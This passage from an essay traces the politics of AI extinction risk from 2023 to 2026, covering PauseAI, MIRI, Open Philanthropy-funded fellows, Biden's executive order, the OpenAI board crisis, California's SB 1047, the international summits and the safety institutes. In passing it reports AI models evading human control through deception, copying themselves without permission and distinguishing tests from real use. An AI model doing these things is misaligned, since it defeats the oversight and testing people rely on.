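Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement, where some campaigners negotiate with meat companies while others protest outside them or break into farms to film the animals. The radicals make the negotiators look reasonable. In AI safety, she argued, almost everyone was a negotiator, and the negotiators depended on the companies for jobs and for permission to test their models. She also thought that working at an AI company confuses the public, because most people don't expect someone who fears a technology to help build it. She openly wanted delay for its own sake. American environmental reviews take federal agencies an average of 3.4 years, and she wrote that a few extra years would be "a godsend" to someone expecting catastrophe within five.

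The anonymous researcher thought public pressure would backfire. Companies would do safety work that looked good but didn't necessarily help, and the best alignment research is technical and hard to explain. Politicians might pass ineffective measures comparable to bans on plastic straws. If the issue became partisan, Congress might fail to pass laws it would otherwise have passed quietly. In *Am I taking crazy pills?*, a thread about why effective altruists weren't demanding a pause, one commenter feared that a short-term win might do nothing for lasting controls such as monitoring the world's computing power.

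Elmore replied that campaigners only have to convey what the public wants, since legislators write the details. She conceded the danger of polarisation, and imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and everyone who disliked him turning against it overnight. But she expected AI to become political whether or not the safety community took part, and thought the companies would tell the story if it stayed silent. I find this persuasive as an argument against silence, but less so as an argument that a pause is the right demand, and it leaves the worry about cosmetic safety work mostly unanswered.

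Public support may also be shallower than polls suggest. The post that the Observatory's founder commented on summarizes conversations in which people called AI a scam that doesn't really work and an excuse for layoffs. Someone who believes that might sign a petition for a pause without fearing extinction.

Longterm Wiki lists no policy wins for PauseAI. The group has also had to respond to alleged threats and violence by people it does not control. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* linked the threat to a reported member of a different group, Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence. PauseAI did so again in 2026 after an attack whose alleged perpetrator had reportedly posted 34 messages in its public chat, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. These cases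 are weak evidence about ordinary protesters, but cautious insiders had feared this kind of association.

### Honesty, and MIRI's turn to the public

Some critics thought the inside strategy was dishonest as well as weak. In October 2023 Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe described safety researchers, investors and politicians they had met who privately wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought that impossible. To keep their credibility, they said, these people argued in public only for what seemed feasible. The essay's title called this cowardice, and EA Forum readers voted the essay down to −5 points. Karnofsky published his own views two days later, saying several people had asked him to be explicit.

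MIRI went furthest in the direction Leahy wanted. It began scaling back its technical research in late 2020 and turned to policy and communications in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was moving too slowly to prevent disaster, and the public's response to the 2023 warnings gave them a little hope of a political solution. In early 2024, MIRI wrote that such policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed worse.

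MIRI's communications strategy, published that May, aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce any law to a useless compromise, so it planned to tell officials and voters bluntly that the technology was going to kill them and their children. As a smaller request, it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development quickly if they decided to. MIRI left protests to others, saying they did not suit its strengths. One of its researchers opposed the whole change of direction, arguing that technical evidence for officials and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public.

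The strategy also mentioned a short, powerful book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The "it" in the title means a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and MIRI still thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built superintelligence. Some effective altruists found the claim overconfident. Another complained on the EA Forum that the safety community had undercut a rare memorable slogan when it should have kept repeating it.

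The case for MIRI's bluntness depends heavily on its estimate of the danger. If nearly any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, it hardly matters which company or country is ahead, and a compromise that merely slows the careful ones is worthless. The anonymous researcher said this premise was the main point on which they and Bensinger disagreed. People who think the risk is 10 or 20 per cent have good reason to care who builds AI and how, and to accept partial measures that MIRI would regard as failures.

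### Why campaigners got little money

Campaigners also complained that the movement's funders avoided public campaigns to keep their access to AI companies. There is some basis for this. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI had come with a seat on the company's board, and Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic. None of the large grants described earlier went to a protest group.

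Most of those grants, however, date from before PauseAI existed. The same records list grants to the Center for AI Safety and FLI, which both sought publicity. The funders seem to have been much more willing to fund groups that put eminent people's warnings in the newspapers than groups that organized protests. That pattern fits a wish to keep access, but it fits doubt that protests work just as well, and Karnofsky's writing since 2016 would lead one to expect such doubt.

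The most detailed complaint came from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for strict AI laws and ran short of money in 2025. He wrote that Thomas, an early leader of the center, had lost interest in it, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had read far too much into this because they had no formal criteria for judging grants. He did not blame access to companies. Others on the EA Forum replied that when every major funder turns a group down there is usually a reason, and that funders have little incentive to make it public. This dispute was about lobbying, which is closer to the inside strategy than to protest.

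Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, gave another explanation in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast that its hosts call "pretty one sided". He said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that after that a project had to be obviously safe for the funder's image as well as good. A protest group would fail that test even if no funder cared about access to companies.

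Open Philanthropy answered that it had limited money, staff and knowledge, that it turned down the vast majority of opportunities, and that outsiders could not infer its reasons from a rejection. This is reasonable for any single grant, but it makes the charge almost impossible to test from outside. A reply in *lukeprog's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread about the funder's choices, accepted that donors may follow their own values but argued that a donor on whom a whole field depends should say openly which kinds of work it will not fund, so that others can fund them.

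A few did so anyway. Michael Dickens, an individual donor, gave to PauseAI through the funding site Manifund and argued there that public advocacy was probably the best use of an extra dollar, partly because technical research already had more support. By 2026 much of the leadership had moved the same way. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities, and criticizes the field for not yet acting on it. Its author admits to having a stake in the matter.

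## How the concern reached Washington, 2023 to 2024

While campaigners and insiders argued about protests, Open Philanthropy was already paying people to advise the American government. Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously directed the Singularity Institute and now led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, thought this quiet work achieved more than publicity. Posting as lukeprog on the EA Forum, he credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who had worked mostly behind the scenes for years. His examples included the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Critics of much the same activity objected that private donors were choosing who advised elected officials.

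### How a fellowship works

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship in US policy on AI and biotechnology. It said that managing the long-term effects of such technologies was one of its top priorities, and that government policy would shape those effects. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped start the Georgetown policy centre (CSET), ran the project. In 2022 it became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

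The seed money was $2,869,940 for a first class of 15 fellows, whom Open Philanthropy lists by name. That is about $191,000 each, including overheads and grants to some host organisations. Only five of the 15 went into government, two to the Senate and three to federal agencies. The other ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, such as the Brookings Institution.

The funder's priorities had the most effect at the selection stage. Applicants needed an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity or related technologies, and had to write a statement of motivation, but they didn't need policy experience. They also didn't have to believe that AI might kill everyone, though people who thought of AI as ordinary software had less reason to apply.

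Most fellows trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, plus a weekend in Washington. They learned how to write for policymakers and who the important players were. Staff then coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, and fellows and host offices had to choose each other. Offices were keen because they got a full-time specialist for free. A similar programme, TechCongress, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020.

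Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises $130,000 for most fellows in the 2027 class, $78,000 for recent graduates, and at least $190,000 for a new senior fellow grade.

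Fellows take instructions from the host office. In Congress, their work includes researching policy, drafting bills and preparing members for hearings. If a senator wants to know whether the government should license AI models, the fellow may be the only person in the office who has thought about it. The senator then gets advice that reflects the foundation's priority, without the foundation having to give the fellow any orders.

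The influence can also outlast the fellowship. Horizon reports that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Earlier, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* put the figure at 100 per cent, though Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. The fellows had applied to a programme for launching policy careers, so some would presumably have had such careers without it.

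Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, but Horizon's 2024 funding is harder to trace. The largest gifts for that year listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, are $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations pass on money from donors they don't have to name publicly, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from effective altruists.

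### What Politico documented and what it inferred

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for such staff.

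Politico documented the fellows' placements and the funding, and inferred that the fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared this would draw Congress away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

The critics included Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies how to audit AI systems. She argued that Open Philanthropy favoured licensing because only a few large firms could meet the terms, and those firms were in its network. In remarks that The New American reprinted, she said a licensing regime "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic make this a reasonable suspicion. But Blumenthal, who had by then proposed licensing, had heard Altman recommend it at the May hearing, so he could have arrived at his plan without the fellow's influence.

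Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He described it as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, which is not quite right, since a foundation, not AI companies, paid the salaries.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation, whose founders had started the fellowship as consultants before they could set up a legal entity. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. His denial is convincing for the classes after 2022, but less so for the first class, which included Heinrich's fellow, because Open Philanthropy had advertised that programme under its own name and reserved a say in whether fellowships were renewed. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had run the programme independently even then. He added that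 Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

The evidence from the fellows' own records is mixed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked in support of export controls, a cause that many effective altruists share with national security hawks. Others have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. A fellow at the health department helped run the programme that sent out free COVID tests.

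Horizon was also small by Washington's standards. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. However, its fellows worked inside the offices where lobbyists had to ask for meetings.

The concern reached the Senate's agenda in the autumn of 2023, when Schumer held nine closed forums on AI. The title of one, on 6 December, included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Janet Haven, whose institute Data & Society studies the social effects of AI, submitted *Written Statement of Janet Haven* to that forum, so the senators had invited at least one person from outside the group focused on extinction risk. The other forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections and privacy.

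### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies training "dual-use foundation models" to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, security and safety test results. The order defined these as powerful general models that could pose serious risks to security. It gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third was the closest the order came to the argument about extinction.

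Nobody could reliably predict these abilities before training a model, so until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is roughly five times what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

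The order also made companies report any computing cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which took about 100,000 of the best chips then on sale. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would take about a month. No publicly known model had passed that threshold when Biden signed the order. FLI had asked in its March letter for a pause and for the tracking of large clusters. The order included a version of the tracking but no pause.

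In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a research institute best known for its work for the American military, had helped write the order. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded the Georgetown centre and then worked in Biden's White House until June 2022. At an internal meeting in October he said RAND's analyses had "informed" an important executive action due the following week. Politico also reported that a senior RAND scientist and colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4.

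RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described a smaller role for RAND, saying it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes a reply in which he said that RAND exists to research critical topics and share that research. The two accounts differ mainly over how much of the text came from RAND, and neither side has published the drafts.

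Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in a hostile letter to Matheny that a RAND official had made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and that all six appear in the order. This could mean that RAND shaped the order, or that it told the senators what it knew the White House was already considering.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion. According to Open Philanthropy, he used the first $5.5 million to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* dates the other $10.5 million to October, the month Biden signed the order, so that money is very unlikely to have paid for much of the drafting. The $16 million was also small compared with RAND's annual revenue of more than $300 million, most of which comes from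 government.

Matheny's own roles are better evidence of a connection. He was on Horizon's board, and in September 2023 Anthropic named him one of five trustees of the body that helps choose its directors. Cruz's letter treats him as still a trustee a year later, but Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz also calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

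The concern also reached Washington through the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while an official there, hired Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown centre. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Buchanan helped to design the chip controls and advised Biden on AI. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Though critical of the arrangement, the Examiner cautions that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

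That seems the fairest reading of the order too. People from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded contributed to the part about the most powerful models. But the order contained more than 100 instructions to agencies, and many of these, on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, came from elsewhere. No one knows how many outside-funded staff helped carry it out. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz complained that agencies don't have to report such staff to the government's personnel office, and he was right that this leaves the public with no count.

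In April 2024 RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider permanent laws, but Congress passed none. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but never completed it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

### Five days at OpenAI

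On 17 November 2023, less than three weeks after Biden signed the order, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman and Brockman, his co-founder, held the other two seats. A nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to investors.

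Toner and McCauley had clear links to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining the Georgetown centre, and became a director of OpenAI in 2021, the year Karnofsky left the board. McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and worked part-time at RAND.

The board said only that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered both men jobs, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. The signatories included Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

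Since the directors had explained so little, others supplied an explanation. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". There was some evidence for this. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman had tried to remove her from the board over it. During the crisis she reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Reuters reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined.

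The evidence against is stronger. Two votes out of six could not remove anyone, and neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo was known as an effective altruist. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two days during the crisis and was himself worried about AI, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm hired by the new board reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, attributing the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. (OpenAI published only a summary, and had an interest in calming its investors.)

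In later accounts, the directors also questioned Altman's honesty. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had misinformed it about safety procedures. Sutskever confirmed under oath in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A director who wasn't worried about extinction could have voted to remove him on those grounds, but one who thought the company might build something lethal would have been less willing to overlook them. This makes it hard to separate concern about honesty completely from concern about AI risk.

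Whatever the motive, the result was discouraging for the inside strategy. Six years after Karnofsky joined the board, it used its greatest power and lost within five days, because the staff and the computing power could go to Microsoft. The staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If directors could not restrain a company from within, the case for restraining it by law looked stronger.

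### California's SB 1047

The most serious attempt at such a law was a California bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write and promote a bill. The sponsor with the closest ties to effective altruists' money was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

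The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the same number as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage;
- deaths or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, where a person doing the same would be committing a crime.

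The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. The list of harms does not include the word "extinction", and a lawmaker could support the whole bill out of fear of terrorists and hackers.

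Companies' positions on the bill did not match what their leaders had signed the year before.

| Company | Did its head sign the extinction statement? | Position on the bill in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (Altman) | Against; wanted federal rules instead |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Hassabis) | Google, its parent, objected |
| Anthropic | Yes (Amodei) | Benefits probably exceeded the costs, after changes |
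| xAI | No (Musk) | Musk was in favour |
| Meta | No | Against |

Anthropic had first asked for large changes to the bill. Wiener accepted several in August, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting when the state could sue before any harm had happened. OpenAI argued that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. Congress was not close to doing so, which weakened the argument. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter in favour of the bill.

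Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li feared that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

The simplest theory of regulatory capture explains the bill poorly, because it exempted nearly every newcomer and applied to the large companies. Three of the largest fought it, much as OpenAI had fought parts of the EU's AI Act.

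The legislature passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. A threshold based on computing power does go out of date. If language models improved as fast as the image recognition systems in Barnett's estimate, a task that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024 would take a quarter as many 18 months later. But the bill would have let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027, and a law that missed some dangerous models could still have covered others.

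California's bill about AI catastrophe did not become law that year, but Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills within 30 days. These addressed present harms, on matters such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated images.

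## How extinction risk entered international policy, 2023 to 2026

Britain put AI extinction risk on the diplomatic agenda in 2023, after a quick change of mind. In March, a government white paper on AI summed up existential risk as "high impact, low probability". By November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was hosting an international summit on the dangers of the most capable models.

### Britain's turn in 2023

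On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Center for AI Safety only published its extinction statement six days later, so the mention of "existential threats" more likely came from the pause letter and the three executives. They agreed to work closely with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding, but accepted no binding limits.

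Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in Anthropic and Conjecture, became head of the taskforce in June. In April he had warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Ministers had first wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. Hogarth moved the emphasis to safety, and in September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

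Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations had taken money from effective altruist donors: the Center for AI Safety, ARC Evals (now METR) and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had started with FTX money. ARC Evals tested whether AI systems could become catastrophically dangerous. Its parent body had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $3.25 million from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.25 million from FTX's foundation, which it promised to give back. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who joined the taskforce as a researcher, held a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant and called himself "EA-adjacent".

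Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for Sunak, spoke at an effective altruism conference in London that June and urged anyone who cared about AI safety to join the government or take a secondment there. He also said that talk of the apocalypse was usually a poor way to persuade officials. Two think tanks with links to the movement, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, worked with staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper about regulating frontier models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented it to Sunak's advisers.

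A government spokesperson disputed that EA had influenced Britain's AI policy, and said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". That may well be true of Clifford, but the taskforce's partners and researchers had relied on the movement's money. Their funding doesn't show that they changed Sunak's mind, however. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, said that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. "I just think the world’s gotten worse," he said. The timing supports him. ChatGPT and the company heads made ministers want advice about extreme risks, and the movement had spent years paying to train people who could give it.

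### Officials quote the warning

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, took up the extinction statement within two weeks. On 12 June he said the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening", and loudest from the developers who had designed it. He also said scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. They had signed a slightly weaker claim, that governments should give the two risks similar priority. In July Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, where Guterres again cited the technology's creators. The council also heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who had signed the statement.

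Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the sentence on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September. She proposed an expert panel on AI like the one that reviews climate science for governments. Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October. He said in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, but nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers had been "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June.

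So the statement made the subject respectable, as its organisers wanted. The speeches are weaker evidence that the speakers found the argument convincing, because all three relied mainly on the signatories' reputations, and a politician can quote a warning by eminent scientists at very little risk.

### Four summits and what governments signed

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a reference to the alignment problem. They did not use the word "extinction" or promise to limit any model.

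Sunak said the UK's AI Safety Summit would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*), which was a lot to claim for a voluntary text. He also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found the announcement short on detail. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, judged the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough that was nowhere near solving every problem. This seems about right, since getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was an achievement. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris, the American vice president, disputed what counts as existential, asking whether it was not existential for an old person to lose health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

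European legislators repeated the Bletchley phrase about control and human intent almost exactly in the preamble to the AI Act of 2024, in a list of risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The act, which unlike Biden's order is still in force, requires developers of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code of practice that experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 includes loss of control among them. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

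The later summits moved away from this language.

| Summit | Wording closest to catastrophe or loss of control | Who endorsed the text | What else came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | British and American safety institutes; an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "severe risks", including models able to "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Safety commitments by 16 companies; a plan for a network of institutes |
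| Paris, February 2025 | None; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | About 60 countries, including China and India, without the US or Britain | A foundation for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; mostly about access and shared benefits | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and knowledge |

At Seoul, ministers were more specific than they had been at Bletchley, and described models that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The companies' promises went further. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes them as commitments to identify, assess and manage risks. Each company would say in advance what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not stay below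 that level. These commitments closely resemble the responsible scaling policies that Karnofsky and ARC Evals had been promoting in 2023, and are probably the clearest case of an idea from the movement's circle reaching an intergovernmental summit. The signatories included companies with no link to the movement, such as Meta and China's Zhipu AI. But each company set its own threshold, and some had not published one by the deadline, the Paris summit.

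President Emmanuel Macron wanted to use the Paris summit to attract investment, and announced €109 billion of it for AI in France. His officials dropped "safety" from the summit's name and planned sessions on jobs, culture, the public interest and trust. The politics had also changed. Donald Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had made Western governments worry about falling behind. J. D. Vance, the new American vice president, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Britain also declined, for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

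Critics of extinction warnings did not welcome this shift. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that existential risk had taken "center stage" in 2023, often at the expense of rules against present harms, and that the apparent agreement on guardrails vanished once power shifted towards deregulation. If extinction warnings had been holding back other rules, those rules should have advanced when governments lost interest in extinction, but Vance wanted fewer rules of both kinds. The shift also did not reflect new evidence that AI was safe. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes that the heads of the leading companies were by then predicting human-level AI within about five years, and that some experts who used to dismiss such claims were becoming less sceptical.

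At the New Delhi summit, the Indian government was mainly interested in who would benefit from AI. Frontier companies made new voluntary promises, but these concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. The United States endorsed the declaration, although its delegation said it totally rejected global governance of AI. From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of endorsements roughly tripled as governments removed the difficult parts of the texts, including the word "catastrophic".

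### The institutes, the report and the UN panel

The bodies that governments set up around the first two summits lasted better than the wording. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and study whether the safeguards work. The companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute can't block a release. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says it has more than a hundred technical experts. That makes the British government one of the few that can check some of what AI companies say about their models.

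The Biden administration announced an American institute at the same time, and in 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, a former Open Philanthropy adviser who founded ARC Evals' parent body, to lead the institute's work on AI safety. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed, and ten members formed an international network that November. Three days after the Paris summit, British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test frontier models. The new British name suits concern about extinction at least as well as the old one, because ministers dropped the work on present harms.

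At Bletchley, governments also commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts agreed that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but disagreed about future ones. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition, published in February 2026 without the backing of the United States, reported that some models could tell a test from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable.

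Bengio's report makes no recommendations and is useful mostly because it shows where experts disagree. It gives ministers who have never heard of effective altruism an official source that treats loss of control as an open question. The report is better evidence of acceptance than a speech, because governments with opposed interests nominated its panel. However, the choice of chair was not neutral, since Bengio was already among the most prominent people warning about extinction.

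In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a wider body, a scientific panel of 40 members to write yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It also created an annual dialogue between governments. The panel resembles what von der Leyen had proposed in 2023, but its mandate excludes military uses. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Many of the supporters probably wanted the chance to take part in discussions that Britain's summits had mostly kept for rich countries.

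### China's position

Chinese officials have named loss of control as a risk since at least 2023, though they have usually ranked it below more immediate dangers. The first version of the national AI safety framework, released in September 2024, mentioned that an AI might seek power and try to take control from humans. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation for international talks on AI safety, says that version 3.0, from September 2026, also names loss of control. State media sometimes cover the subject. In February 2026 China Daily printed a *People's Daily* interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026), in which Zeng Yi argued that safety should come first because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be altruistic or malevolent.

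The tone from China was cooler in September, after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay about the dangers of AI. He did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). He worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability, then about cyberattacks.

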